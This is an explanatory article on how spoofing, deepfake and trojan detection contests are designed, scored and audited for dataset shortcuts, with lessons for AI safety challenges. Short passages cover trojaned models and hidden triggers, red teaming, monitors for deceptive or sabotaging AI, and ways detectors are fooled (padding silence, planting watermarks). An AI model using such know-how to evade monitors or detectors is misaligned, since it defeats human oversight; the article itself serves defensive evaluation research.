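# Running AI safety challenges: lessons from spoofing and deepfake detection contests

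## Detection contests and how they are run

In a shared task (also called a contest or challenge), many research teams work on the same problem with the same data, and an organiser ranks them by the same measure. Since 2015, researchers who detect fake speech and video have organised much of their work around such contests. Genuine material, such as a recording of a real person talking, is called *bona fide*. A *spoof* is forged or replayed material meant to pass as bona fide, and a spoof made by a neural network is a *deepfake*. The teams build *detectors*, which score each item by how likely it is to be genuine or forged.

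AI safety researchers hold contests of the same form. In some, each item is a whole AI model, and entrants must determine whether it contains a *trojan*, a deliberately planted hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input, called the trigger.

### Why speech researchers started one

Automatic speaker verification software checks a person's voice to confirm that they are who they claim to be. Synthetic speech or a recording of the right person can fool it. Researchers on face, fingerprint and iris recognition had the same problem with forgeries and were already holding contests when speech researchers took up the idea.

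The founders (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) write that in 2013 the field had no standard datasets, protocols or metrics for spoofing, so nobody could reliably compare different teams' results. If one laboratory reported 3% errors and another 5%, the gap might come from the detectors, the forgeries each laboratory had chosen, or how each counted errors. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) adds that most early studies used in-house recordings with only a few kinds of attack. A detector developed on such recordings may fail on other kinds.

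After a special session at the 2013 Interspeech conference, the organizers prepared the first ASVspoof challenge and presented it at Interspeech 2015. They cared most about how spoofing affects speaker verification, but they limited the contest to spoofing detection because that was simpler to run and let teams with no background in speaker verification enter.

Later editions of ASVspoof widened its scope. The first edition covered text-to-speech and voice conversion (software that turns one person's speech into another's voice), and the second covered replayed recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the first edition to include all three types of attack. The 2021 edition added distortions from coding and transmission, and a deepfake task. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the fifth edition switched from studio recordings of about 100 speakers to crowdsourced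 speech from almost 2,000. That edition also added adversarial attacks, which are forgeries tuned to defeat the detector or the verification system.

### The parts of a contest

An organiser starts from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. The threat model for TrojAI, a US government programme on trojans, assumes a buyer who has outsourced the training of a model and must check the finished product (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The threat model also determines what the contest leaves out. The DeepID challenge covered only injection attacks, where the forger alters the digital image itself, and excluded forged cards held up to a camera (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*).

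Organizers then split the data into at least three parts. Entrants build their detectors on a labeled *training set* and tune them on a *development set*. They are ranked on a *hidden test set*, whose labels they never see. In ASVspoof 2015, no speaker appeared in more than one part. Five forging algorithms produced the fakes in the training and development sets. The test set used those five and five more, because a real defender cannot know which attack will come. ADD, a Chinese series on audio deepfakes, went further in 2023. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists six generators for the training fakes and 22 sources for the test fakes, including commercial voice services. Such splits remove some *shortcuts* (accidental features of a dataset that give the answer away), but far from all.

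Contests differ in how much of the test they hide from entrants. In the 2021 edition described in *ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021), teams received the test audio without labels and sent back one score per file. In other contests, such as TrojAI, entrants submit their program and the organiser runs it on data they never see. Reese and colleagues explain that a take-home test would have let people inspect the models by hand, when the aim was automatic detection. Running the programs this way took extra engineering, because research code is usually written to run under its author's supervision and here it had to run unattended. The NTIRE 2026 contest on degraded face images combined the two methods. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, released the test images 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per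 team. They then ran the leading teams' code on a second set that no entrant had seen.

Most organisers also publish *baseline systems*, working detectors that newcomers can build on and that serve as a reference point in the ranking. *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) supplied six, by training three standard designs with and without an extra set of adaptation data. Organisers can also use baselines to set the difficulty. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest on synthetic speech in which the organisers adjusted the easiest task until two existing detectors each reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83, which left entrants room to improve without making the task hopeless.

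While the contest runs, a *leaderboard* shows the scores so far. It keeps teams working but weakens the test, because every score tells a team a little about the hidden data. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent", in which teams change something, submit, and keep whatever raised the score. Organisers have two usual defences. They can compute the public scores on only part of the data, as SAFE did with 10 of its 21 sources of real speech and 7 of its 13 speech generators, or they can keep a *holdout set*, a second hidden set that the leaderboard never uses, to check later whether entries were fitted to the test set.

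A contest's final ranking may rest on different data from its leaderboard. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the contest closed on 31 March 2020, and that the organisers spent April and May running the submitted models on 10,000 separate videos to determine the winners. DeepID combined two test sets, giving a weight of 0.3 to mock identity cards like those in the training data and 0.7 to a private collection of real documents.

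The last stage is the *report*, in which organisers publish an overview of the results, usually with descriptions of the leading systems. In NTIRE, each team wrote up its own method. How useful the contest is to people who did not enter depends on what the organisers release afterwards. ASVspoof published its data, and a later contest on speaker verification, *SASV 2022* (2022), drew on the 2019 release. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge released all their models but only the training labels, so when *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tried a new method on them, it had to hold back a tenth of the labelled training models as a substitute test set.

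### Two measures, on ten clips

Two measures recur throughout, and a small example can illustrate both. Suppose a detector scores five real clips and five fakes, with a high score meaning "probably real".

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | real | real | real | fake | real | fake | real | fake | fake | fake |

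To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold θ and accept everything above it. Two kinds of error follow, which Yi and colleagues define for ADD 2022 in this way:

- false-alarm rate at θ = fakes scoring above θ ÷ all fakes
- miss rate at θ = real clips scoring below θ ÷ all real clips

Raising the threshold θ lowers the share of fakes accepted and raises the share of real clips rejected. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and a lower EER is better. With θ at 0.5, one of the five fakes is accepted (the one at 0.70) and one of the five real clips is rejected (the one at 0.35), so the EER is 20%. With θ at 0.75, no fakes would be accepted, but two of the five real clips would be rejected.

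*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive item above a random negative one. With real clips as the positives, five real clips and five fakes make 25 pairs, and the real clip scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three pairs, the fake at 0.70 scores above two real clips and the fake at 0.40 scores above one. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%, where chance would give 50%. The curve plots the share of positives accepted against the share of negatives accepted as θ moves, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order. Some organisers write AUC instead of AUROC.

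AUROC can change while the EER stays the same. If the fake at 0.70 had scored 0.99 instead, it would outrank all five real clips and AUROC would drop to 76%, but the EER would still be 20%. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither shows whether a threshold fixed in advance will work, which is a question of *calibration*.

### Trojans, red teaming and monitors

The *TrojAI* page of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives an example of a trojan. A classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker trains it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. It works normally on every other picture, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the users would notice.

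In a trojan-detection contest, detectors classify complete trained models, rather than clips, as clean or trojaned. The TrojAI test team made 19,264 such models, about half of them with trojans. In other contests, entrants must find the trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which entrants knew the text that a trojaned language model would produce and had to find the input that produced it.

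*Red teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. A red-teaming contest ranks the attackers. The deepfake contest ADD was similar. One group of entrants generated speech to fool another group's detectors, and the organisers ranked the generators by *deception success rate*, the share of all the detectors' decisions on the generated clips that were wrong.

A *monitor* is a detector that reads an AI system's outputs, actions or internal activity and flags harmful or deceptive behaviour. It differs from a trojan detector mostly in timing, since TrojAI's detectors inspected a model before it was deployed, whereas a monitor checks the system while it is in use.

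### The contests

Organisers report contest size in different units, so the sizes below count teams, clips or models. The team numbers for the trojan contests come from a comparison in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026). The ADD 2023 row follows the organisers' first paper, *ADD 2023* (Yi, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

| Contest | Task | Size | Ranking measure | Source |
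|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2015 | Synthetic and converted speech | 16 teams; 106 speakers | EER | Wu and colleagues |
| ASVspoof 2017 | Replayed speech | – | EER | *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Synthetic, converted and replayed speech | 25,380 training clips (synthetic and converted speech) | Tandem DCF | *SASV 2022* |
| ASVspoof 2021 | The same after transmission; deepfakes | Training data of 2019, new test data | Tandem DCF; EER for deepfakes | Delgado and colleagues |
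| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019–20 | Face video | 2,114 participants; 115,000 training videos | Log loss | Meta |
| ADD 2022 | Noisy, partly fake and adversarial speech | Over 120 teams requested data | EER; deception success rate | Yi and colleagues |
| ADD 2023 | Adds locating the fake part and naming the generator | 145 teams requested data | EER, deception success rate, F1 and accuracy, by track | Yi and colleagues |
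| ASVspoof 5, 2024 | Crowdsourced speech, adversarial attacks | 53 teams; about 680,000 test clips | Minimum DCF | Wang and colleagues |
| SAFE, 2025 | Synthetic speech: raw, compressed, disguised | 12 teams; 90 hours of audio | Balanced accuracy | Trapeznikov and colleagues |
| DeepID, 2025 | Forged identity documents | 26 teams; 20,000 private test documents | Weighted F1 | Korshunov and colleagues |
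| NTIRE, 2026 | Degraded face images | 337 participants; 1,000 images in each test set | AUROC | Hopf and colleagues |
| TrojAI, announced 2019, rounds 2020–24 | Trojans in many kinds of model | Up to 31 teams; 19,264 models | Cross-entropy, later AUROC | Reese and colleagues |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Trojans in image classifiers | Up to 18 teams | AUROC (detection track) | Kotowski and colleagues |
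| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Triggers in a language model | Up to 26 teams; 1,000 triggers | Recall; attack success rate | Kotowski and colleagues |

A *detection cost function* (DCF) is a weighted sum of two kinds of error, accepting fakes and rejecting real items. The tandem version scores the detector together with a speaker-verification system. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows steeply as a detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on real items with the accuracy on fakes. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positives that are flagged.

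Newer contests go beyond labelling media as real or fake. Kotowski and colleagues ran one with the European Space Agency from May to August 2025, in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. In *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues asked for a written explanation alongside the verdict on each image. *AT-ADD* (2026) describes a contest on all types of audio deepfakes.

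### What the two kinds of task share, and where they part

Adversaries create both forged voices and trojans, and they can study published detectors and change their methods, so a detector faces new attacks after its release. Yi and colleagues gave the rapid arrival of new speech generators as one reason for founding ADD. Trojans have also changed. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that are now whole topics, such as computer science, rather than fixed words.

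Fakes are also rare in real use, but contest data seldom reflect this. NTIRE's test sets are half fake, and ASVspoof 5 has nearly four spoofed clips for every genuine one. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 calls to a bank are forged, and a detector misclassifies 1% of forged calls and 1% of genuine ones. It catches 99 forgeries but also flags 999 genuine calls, so about ten in every eleven flags are wrong. The same problem arises when monitoring an AI system that behaves well nearly all the time.

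Spoofing and trojan detection contests differ in how certain their labels are. An organiser who records a speaker and then clones the voice knows for certain which clip is which. Material that organisers didn't make themselves has to be judged by someone, including the part of the Deepfake Detection Challenge's final test that came from the internet. The label on a planted trojan is also certain, but the label "clean" is less so. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may be trojaned or just badly trained.

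Deceptive behaviour is harder to label than spoofed recordings. A transcript can show that a model gave a false answer, but not whether it made a mistake or was trying to mislead, and the organiser has no recording session to check. An organiser can instruct a model to sabotage a task and label the transcript "sabotage", but that label only records the instruction. A monitor that does well on such transcripts may have learned to detect obedience to that instruction rather than deception.

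## Building test data that does not give the answer away

In a spoofing contest, the genuine clips and the fakes are made differently. People speak the genuine clips into a microphone, while the fakes come from a generator or from playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again. The two kinds of file are then cut, converted and saved, often with different software. A detector can use any difference these steps leave behind as a shortcut for telling fakes from genuine clips. Hiding the test labels does not prevent this, because the test set is usually produced the same way as the training set, so a detector that relies on the shortcut scores well on both.

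Researchers have found such shortcuts in several of the field's main datasets, mostly after other teams had already published results on them.

### Runs of zeros in ASVspoof 2017

The 2017 edition of ASVspoof was about replayed speech. Its genuine clips came from RedDots, a collection of short fixed phrases that volunteers had recorded on Android phones. To make the spoofs, contributors played those recordings aloud and recorded them again in offices, homes and on balconies. Some of the phone recordings contained stretches in which every sample was exactly zero. Delgado, Todisco and colleagues explain in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0* that these zeros had mattered little for research on speaker verification. In replay detection, however, they gave the answer away. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it in a room with a microphone removes exact zeros, so any clip that contained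 them had to be genuine.

Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, found the problem by looking inside a simple detector. It consists of two statistical models, one of genuine speech and one of replayed speech. For each short frame of audio it compares how probable the frame is under the two models, and it averages the result over the clip:

score = (1/T) × Σ [log P(frame t | genuine) − log P(frame t | replayed)]

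Here T is the number of frames. In one genuine file, frames 3 to 6 had almost no probability under the replay model. Because the score is an average, a few frames with a very large difference can outweigh all the speech that follows. When Chettri and Sturm copied those frames into other files, the detector classified those files as genuine. Adding the frames to every test file raised the EER of their best detector from 14.8% to 44.4%, close to guessing.

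When they instead cut the first 60 milliseconds from every file and retrained the detector, its EER was 17.7%. So the zeros had lowered its EER by only about three points in ordinary use, but a forger who knew about them could have done far more damage than that.

Researchers at three institutions, in Brazil, Switzerland and the UK, told the organisers about the anomalies, and the organisers released a corrected version 2.0 in February 2018, but the correction was incomplete. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, listened to and visually inspected all the training and development clips in the new version, along with the genuine test clips. In the training set, 19% of genuine files still began with more than 10 milliseconds of zero-valued silence, while none of the replayed files did. An abrupt click came at the start of 36% of the genuine files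 and 2% of the replayed ones. A telephone dial tone came at the start of 46% of the replayed files, because contributors had saved time by stringing many phrases together with tones in between, replaying the whole string, and cutting it up again at the tones.

Detectors hardly used the dial tones, even though these were the most common of these differences and no genuine file had one. When Chettri and colleagues cut the tones out, five detectors changed at most 2.2% of their decisions on the affected development clips. The clicks had a much larger effect. Removing them made one neural network reject 118 of 513 genuine test clips that it had previously accepted. Adding a click to the 10,722 fakes that the same network had caught made it accept 4,909 of them. Finding a difference between the classes is therefore not enough to show that detectors rely on it, which requires testing whether the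 difference changes the decisions of working detectors.

### Leading silence in ASVspoof 2019

The 2019 edition had a cruder shortcut in the part of the data that covers synthetic and converted speech. People who record themselves usually pause before they begin, while speech synthesisers usually start at once because their developers trim silence from the training recordings. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network using only the length of the silence before the first word in each clip. On the test set, it reached an EER of 15.1% and up to 85% accuracy.

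On the development set, the same network had an EER of 31.1%. The test set contained more synthesisers whose output started without a pause, so an organiser who checked only the development data would have seen a much weaker shortcut. The shortcut was still present in the 2021 edition, where the silence-only network had EERs of 19.9% and 17.4% on the two speech tasks the team tried.

Müller and colleagues then trained three full detectors twice, once on the original clips and once with the silence at both ends trimmed from all the data.

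| Detector | Development EER, silence kept | Development EER, trimmed | Test EER, silence kept | Test EER, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

With the silence removed, all three models did worse on the test set than the network that had only the silence. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 contest, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. When the team trimmed the test clips but not the training data, the LSTM's EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

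With the pauses trimmed from the audio, the detectors still mostly worked on the development fakes, which come from the same algorithms as the training fakes, but they failed on the new algorithms in the test set. Much of their apparent ability to catch unfamiliar forgeries had come from noticing a missing pause.

Whether this counts as cheating is debatable, because if synthesisers really do leave out pauses, a missing pause is evidence of synthesis. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for treating it as evidence. In the 2019 data, silence makes up about 40% of a genuine clip on average, and much less of a clip from most synthesisers. The paper attributes this to text-to-speech software, which models pauses poorly and does not need to pause for breath. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses, so its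 share of silence looks normal. Even then, the silence sounds different. Depending on the method, it may lack background noise or the small sounds of lips and breath, or contain bursts where the software joined two pieces of audio.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call silence a shortcut, and their data show why its length is a poor cue. Speech from one synthesiser design, Tacotron 2, had unusually little silence in the 2019 data but a normal amount in another dataset, because the amount depended on how somebody had run the software. They also showed that a forger can attack detectors by adding silence to both ends of a fake. Müller and colleagues sensibly treat the faint noise within a silence as fair evidence, since a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate it perfectly, but recommend that the duration of silence be distributed the same way in real and fake speech. This is harder than trimming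 all the silence, but it preserves more of the evidence.

### The opposite silence in AV-Deepfake1M

Video datasets had the opposite problem with silence. AV-Deepfake1M contains over a million videos, and its fakes differ from real footage by a few inserted, replaced or deleted words. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) found that the fakes in AV-Deepfake1M begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, too short for a viewer to notice, while the real videos begin with ordinary background noise. Ranking the videos by the length of that silence, with no training, gave an AUROC of 98.2%. The same method gave 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb, an older dataset with nearly the same flaw.

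Smeu and colleagues did not have access to the code that made either dataset, but their guess is that the generated audio came out slightly shorter than the video. A result on FakeAVCeleb fits this guess. Leading silence separated real videos from fake ones perfectly when only the audio was fake, but reached just 62.4% when only the pictures were.

They then tested existing detectors before and after cutting the silence from the test videos. RawNet2, which uses only the audio, fell from 99.9% to 88.1% on AV-Deepfake1M. MDS, which looks for mismatches between sound and picture, fell from 99.2% to 54.9%, so it had learned to detect almost nothing but the silence. A third method, trained only on real videos, scored 52.9% both times, which is close to chance. Cutting the silence did not affect it because it was never trained on silence paired with a "fake" label.

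Testing a detector on a second dataset, a common way to show that it has learned something general, would not have exposed the flaw here because both datasets shared it. Smeu and colleagues checked the Deepfake Detection Challenge data for leading silence, trailing silence and differences in volume, and found none.

### Watermarks

The shortcuts described so far were accidental, but a newer one comes from a safety measure. Some speech generators now add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce so that others can identify it as synthetic. If an organiser collects fakes from these generators, only the fakes in the test set will carry a watermark.

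Müller and Debus (2026) measured this effect in *The Watermark Shortcut*. They trained two copies of AASIST, a standard neural detector, on the 2019 ASVspoof data with the silence trimmed. For one copy, they added the PerTh watermark to every fake in the training set. They then tested both copies on audio with the watermark added to different classes.

| Watermarked test clips | EER, trained without watermarks | EER, trained on watermarked fakes |
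|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |

If the organiser had not noticed the watermarks, the contest would have shown only the top row, where the detector has an EER of 0.7% and would presumably win a prize. In the bottom row, the same detector does worse than chance. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 58% of watermarked genuine recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the copy trained without watermarks. Anyone with the watermarking software could therefore discredit a real recording by watermarking it.

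Müller and Debus also ran this test on a commercial detector through its public interface. Adding the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised the number flagged as fake from 4 to 13. An increase of nine clips is weak evidence on its own, but the detector's average "fakeness" score also rose, from 7.8% to 19.3%, and the vendor confirmed that its training data had contained a lot of PerTh-watermarked speech. The detector still caught essentially all the fakes after their watermark was removed, probably because it had trained on far more varied data and had learned real signs of synthesis as well.

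To fix this, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original training set plus a second copy in which every clip, genuine or fake, carried the watermark, so the watermark no longer predicted whether a clip was fake. The EER on unmarked clips returned to 14.4%, and adding the watermark to genuine speech changed the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point.

### Telling a shortcut from a change of conditions

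A detector can do badly on new data without having relied on a shortcut. Telephone compression, for example, removes detail from speech, which makes any detector's job harder. Researchers call this *domain shift*. An organiser needs to know which of the two has occurred, because a shortcut means the data needs repair, while domain shift may be what the contest should test.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, offer a way to tell them apart. They sort the influences on a clip into three groups:

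- Z, traces that come with synthesis itself, such as phase errors from the component that generates the sound wave
- C_d, incidental choices in how somebody produced the fakes, such as trimming pauses or setting the peak volume
- C_i, outside influences such as codecs and phone lines, which do not depend on whether the speech is real

By their definition, a detector has a shortcut when C_d correlates with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation carries information about C_d even once Z is known. To check the correlation, which requires only the data, Rubio and colleagues computed eleven simple acoustic descriptors for each clip and measured how far apart the genuine and fake distributions were. Descriptors related to silence separated the classes strongly in the 2019 data but hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the organisers had trimmed silence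 and evened out the energy.

To find out what a detector uses, one has to alter the clips. Rubio and colleagues changed one property at a time, kept the detector's threshold fixed, and computed the relative rise in its detection cost:

δ = (DCF on altered clips − DCF on clean clips) ÷ DCF on clean clips

Two detectors built on the same large pretrained speech model differed in their training. One was trained with a standard method of adding noise, the other with a wider mix of distortions that included randomly trimming silence. Adding four seconds of zeros to the front of the fakes gave δ = 63.7 for the first detector and 0.5 for the second. Telephone codecs affected the two about equally, with δ around 0.8 and 0.7, because a change of conditions hurts every detector and not just those that rely on a shortcut.

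The logic is sound, but the headline ratio exaggerates the difference because the standard detector's cost on clean clips was only 0.004. Its cost on padded fakes was about 0.26, while the other detector's rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. So the detector that supposedly ignored silence did no better on padded fakes than the one that depended on it, and did far worse on clean clips. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy considerably degraded overall performance, although by EER it held up better on other datasets. The padding was also long. It lasted four seconds, and the detectors process only about four seconds of audio, so it may have crowded out some of the speech. Organisers who borrow this test would do well to report absolute costs next to the ratios and to keep the changes within the range that occurs in the data.

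Some alterations also destroy real evidence. Filtering out everything below 2 kHz from both classes hurt every detector badly, which Rubio and colleagues attribute to the loss of real traces of synthesis in that band. They prefer to change the silent parts, where they assume such traces are minimal. Zhang and colleagues' findings make that assumption doubtful for trimming, which deletes whatever the silence contained. Padding is safer because it keeps the original silence.

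Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set did not remove the shortcut. The standard detector's detection cost on fakes padded with noise fell from about 0.27 to 0.12, which was still about 20 times its detection cost on clean clips. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had removed the differences in silence and energy from the test data but not from the training data, so the detector learned the same shortcut from the new clips.

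### An audit before release

Checks that take a few days at most would have caught nearly all of these flaws. The first step is to record in writing everything done to each class between its source and the released file, including who cut it, with what software, at what volume, and in which format. The dial tones and the watermarks both had known origins that such a record would have revealed.

The organiser next checks whether someone could win the contest without doing the task. They compute trivial features for every clip, such as its length, file size, peak volume, and the silence at either end, and rank the clips by each feature alone. With 1,000 clips of each class, a feature that carries no information will have an AUROC between roughly 47.5% and 52.5% about 95% of the time. Anything well outside that range needs an explanation. Values far below 50% matter as much as values far above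 it, because a long silence marked real clips in one dataset and fakes in another. A small classifier trained on all the trivial features can also find combinations that give the answer away when no single feature does.

The check for trivial features has to cover the hidden test set as well as the public data, and it should treat each generator separately. Rubio and colleagues found that leading silence could identify the output of some 2019 synthesisers almost by itself but helped little with others, and an average over all the generators would hide that difference. Other kinds of contest need their own lists of trivial features, since clean and trojaned models may differ in incidental statistics of their weights, and staged transcripts of misbehaviour may show signs of the staging.

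Statistical checks will miss flaws that nobody thought to measure. Chettri and colleagues found the clicks and tones by listening, and also came across four files with no speech. Listening to a few hundred clips from each class, in random order, would have been enough to reveal artefacts that affect a third of the files.

For each suspect that turns up, the organiser then needs to know whether detectors use it, and the baseline systems are there to try it on. The test runs in both directions: remove the feature from the class that has it, add it to the class that lacks it, hold the threshold fixed, and count the decisions that change. Some features are impossible to alter cleanly. For those, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, suggest a regression on the detector's scores. In simplified form:

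score = μ + d × (true class) + β × (suspect feature) + clip-specific variation + error

Here μ is the average score of the negative class and d is how far the true class shifts the score. If β is clearly different from zero, the scores vary with the suspect feature even among clips of the same class. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the suspect feature may just be correlated with the real cause, but it needs only a list of scores.

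Most repairs amount to putting both classes through the same processing. In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, deliberately planted shortcuts to show what happens otherwise. They took a simple detector with an EER of 7.9% on the 2019 data and applied MP3 compression to only the genuine clips in both the training and test sets. The EER dropped to zero. When they compressed the genuine clips in training and the fakes in testing, it rose to 99.99%, which means the detector got nearly everything backwards. Varying the compression quality at random from clip to clip did not hide the cue. Adjusting the volume of one class barely affected the simple detector, but a neural detector's EER rose from 1.4% to over 20% when the adjusted class switched between training and testing.

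An organiser can also test for a suspected shortcut within the contest. ASVspoof 2021 had a hidden track on silence, according to Zhang and colleagues. If a team's score falls sharply when the silence is trimmed from the same clips, the team and potential users learn that its detector probably relied on silence.

Some flaws will get through anyway. When one does, the organiser should announce it quickly, list the affected files, give the corrected data a new version number and rerun the baselines on it. The 2017 organisers did much of this and thanked the people who had reported the problem, but Chettri and colleagues cite a paper that still reported an EER of 0% on version 1.0 after the community had acknowledged the flaw. To correct the ranking, the organiser can rerun the teams' programs on the repaired clips if the teams submitted them. With only scores, the organiser can drop the affected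 clips but cannot find out how the detectors would have scored the repaired ones.

### The price of control

Taken far enough, this advice leads to a dataset in which every clip comes from the same kind of speaker in the same kind of room, and the classes differ only in whether the speech is synthetic. Such a dataset contains few shortcuts, but it represents very little of the speech a detector will have to classify in practice.

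ASVspoof's organisers have moved some way from that extreme. The fifth edition's crowdsourced speakers recorded themselves at home on their own microphones, but they were all reading audiobooks aloud, and Wang and colleagues concede that the recordings may still be far less varied than everyday speech. They also defend uniform data for training, because when the genuine clips resemble one another, a detector is more likely to learn from the forgery than from differences in microphones or rooms. They suggest keeping the training data controlled and drawing the test data from many different settings.

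That is probably the best available compromise, provided each setting has both genuine and fake clips. If the podcasts in a test set are all real and the phone calls are all fake, a detector can get the answer from the setting alone. Matched pairs of genuine and fake clips are easy to make in a studio but hard to find on the internet.

Processing both classes identically can also make it unclear what counts as genuine. ASVspoof 5 passed some clips of both classes through a neural codec, a compression program that uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. The rebuilding leaves traces much like those of a speech synthesiser, and some participants asked whether a real voice that has gone through such a codec is still genuine. For the contest, Wang and colleagues kept to defining a spoof by its origin, as a clip produced by speech synthesis or voice conversion. They expect that definition to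 need revision as neural processing becomes a normal part of how real recordings reach the listener.

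## Choosing the measure that ranks the entries

To rank the entries, an organiser has to reduce each team's thousands of scores to one number. Entrants tune their detectors to that number, so the choice of measure affects which kind of detector wins. EER and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Other measures also depend on the values of the scores, the harm from each kind of error, or the system the detector is meant to protect.

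### From equal error rate to tandem cost

ASVspoof ranked its 2015 and 2017 entries by equal error rate (EER). That suited a new field because nobody had to agree on how serious each kind of error is. But a bank would run a spoofing detector alongside its speaker-verification software, so the result depends on both. A fake that gets past the detector does no harm if the verification software then rejects the voice, and either program can turn away a genuine customer.

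For the 2019 edition the organisers therefore adopted the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, which *ASVspoof 2019* defines at a detector threshold θ as:

t-DCF(θ) = [C₀ + C₁ × P_miss(θ) + C₂ × P_fa(θ)] ÷ [C₀ + min(C₁, C₂)]

P_miss and P_fa are the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate. C₀ is the cost of the mistakes the verification software would make even with a perfect detector. C₁ is the weight on the detector's misses, and C₂ is the weight on its false alarms. Both weights depend on assumed costs, on how common customers, impostors and forgers are, and on the verification software's error rates. The more fakes the software accepts, the larger C₂ becomes. The denominator is the cost of a detector that accepts everything or one that rejects everything, whichever is lower, so a result of 1 means the detector adds nothing. The ranking used each entry's lowest value over all thresholds.

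The organisers ran one verification system for everybody and fixed its threshold, so entrants still had to build only a detector. C₀ and the denominator were therefore the same for every team, and the ranking depended only on C₁ × P_miss + C₂ × P_fa. The verification system affected the ranking only by setting the relative weight of the two errors. Because the organisers pooled all the attacks, C₂ reflected an average over all the fakes. A team gained as much by catching fakes that the verification system would have rejected anyway as by catching those that would have fooled it. For selected entries, the organisers also reported the t-DCF on the attack that each one handled worst, which shows weaknesses that pooling hides.

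### The cost function of ASVspoof 5

Many uses of a spoofing detector involve no speaker verification at all, such as checking a recording posted on social media. For the fifth edition, Wang and colleagues gave stand-alone detection its own track and wanted a measure closer to real use than EER. They had two objections to EER. A user has to set the threshold in advance, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. They chose a simpler detection cost function:

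DCF(θ) = β × P_miss(θ) + P_fa(θ)

The constant β is the penalty for rejecting a genuine clip relative to accepting a fake, multiplied by the number of genuine clips per fake. Wang and colleagues assumed that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip, and that 5% of clips are fake. That gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.90. Genuine clips are 19 times as common as fakes, which outweighs the tenfold difference in penalty, so a one-point rise in the miss rate (genuine clips rejected) adds nearly twice as much to the total penalty as a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate (fakes accepted). A system that accepts every clip has a total penalty of exactly 1.

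*MinDCF*, the ranking measure, is the lowest DCF that any threshold gives on the test data. The organiser finds that threshold using the correct labels. In the ten-clip example from the explanation of EER, a threshold of 0.5 made both error rates 20%, which gives a DCF of 1.90 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.58. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 accepts every real clip and two of the five fakes, for a DCF of 0.40. No other threshold gives a lower DCF, so minDCF is 0.40.

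This change of measure hardly affected the results. In each condition, the top three teams would have been the same, in the same order, if ranked by EER. The *closed condition* forbade outside speech data, while the *open condition* allowed it, along with large pretrained speech models. MinDCF weights the errors more realistically than EER, but it also uses only the order of the scores, so the first of the organisers' two objections still applied.

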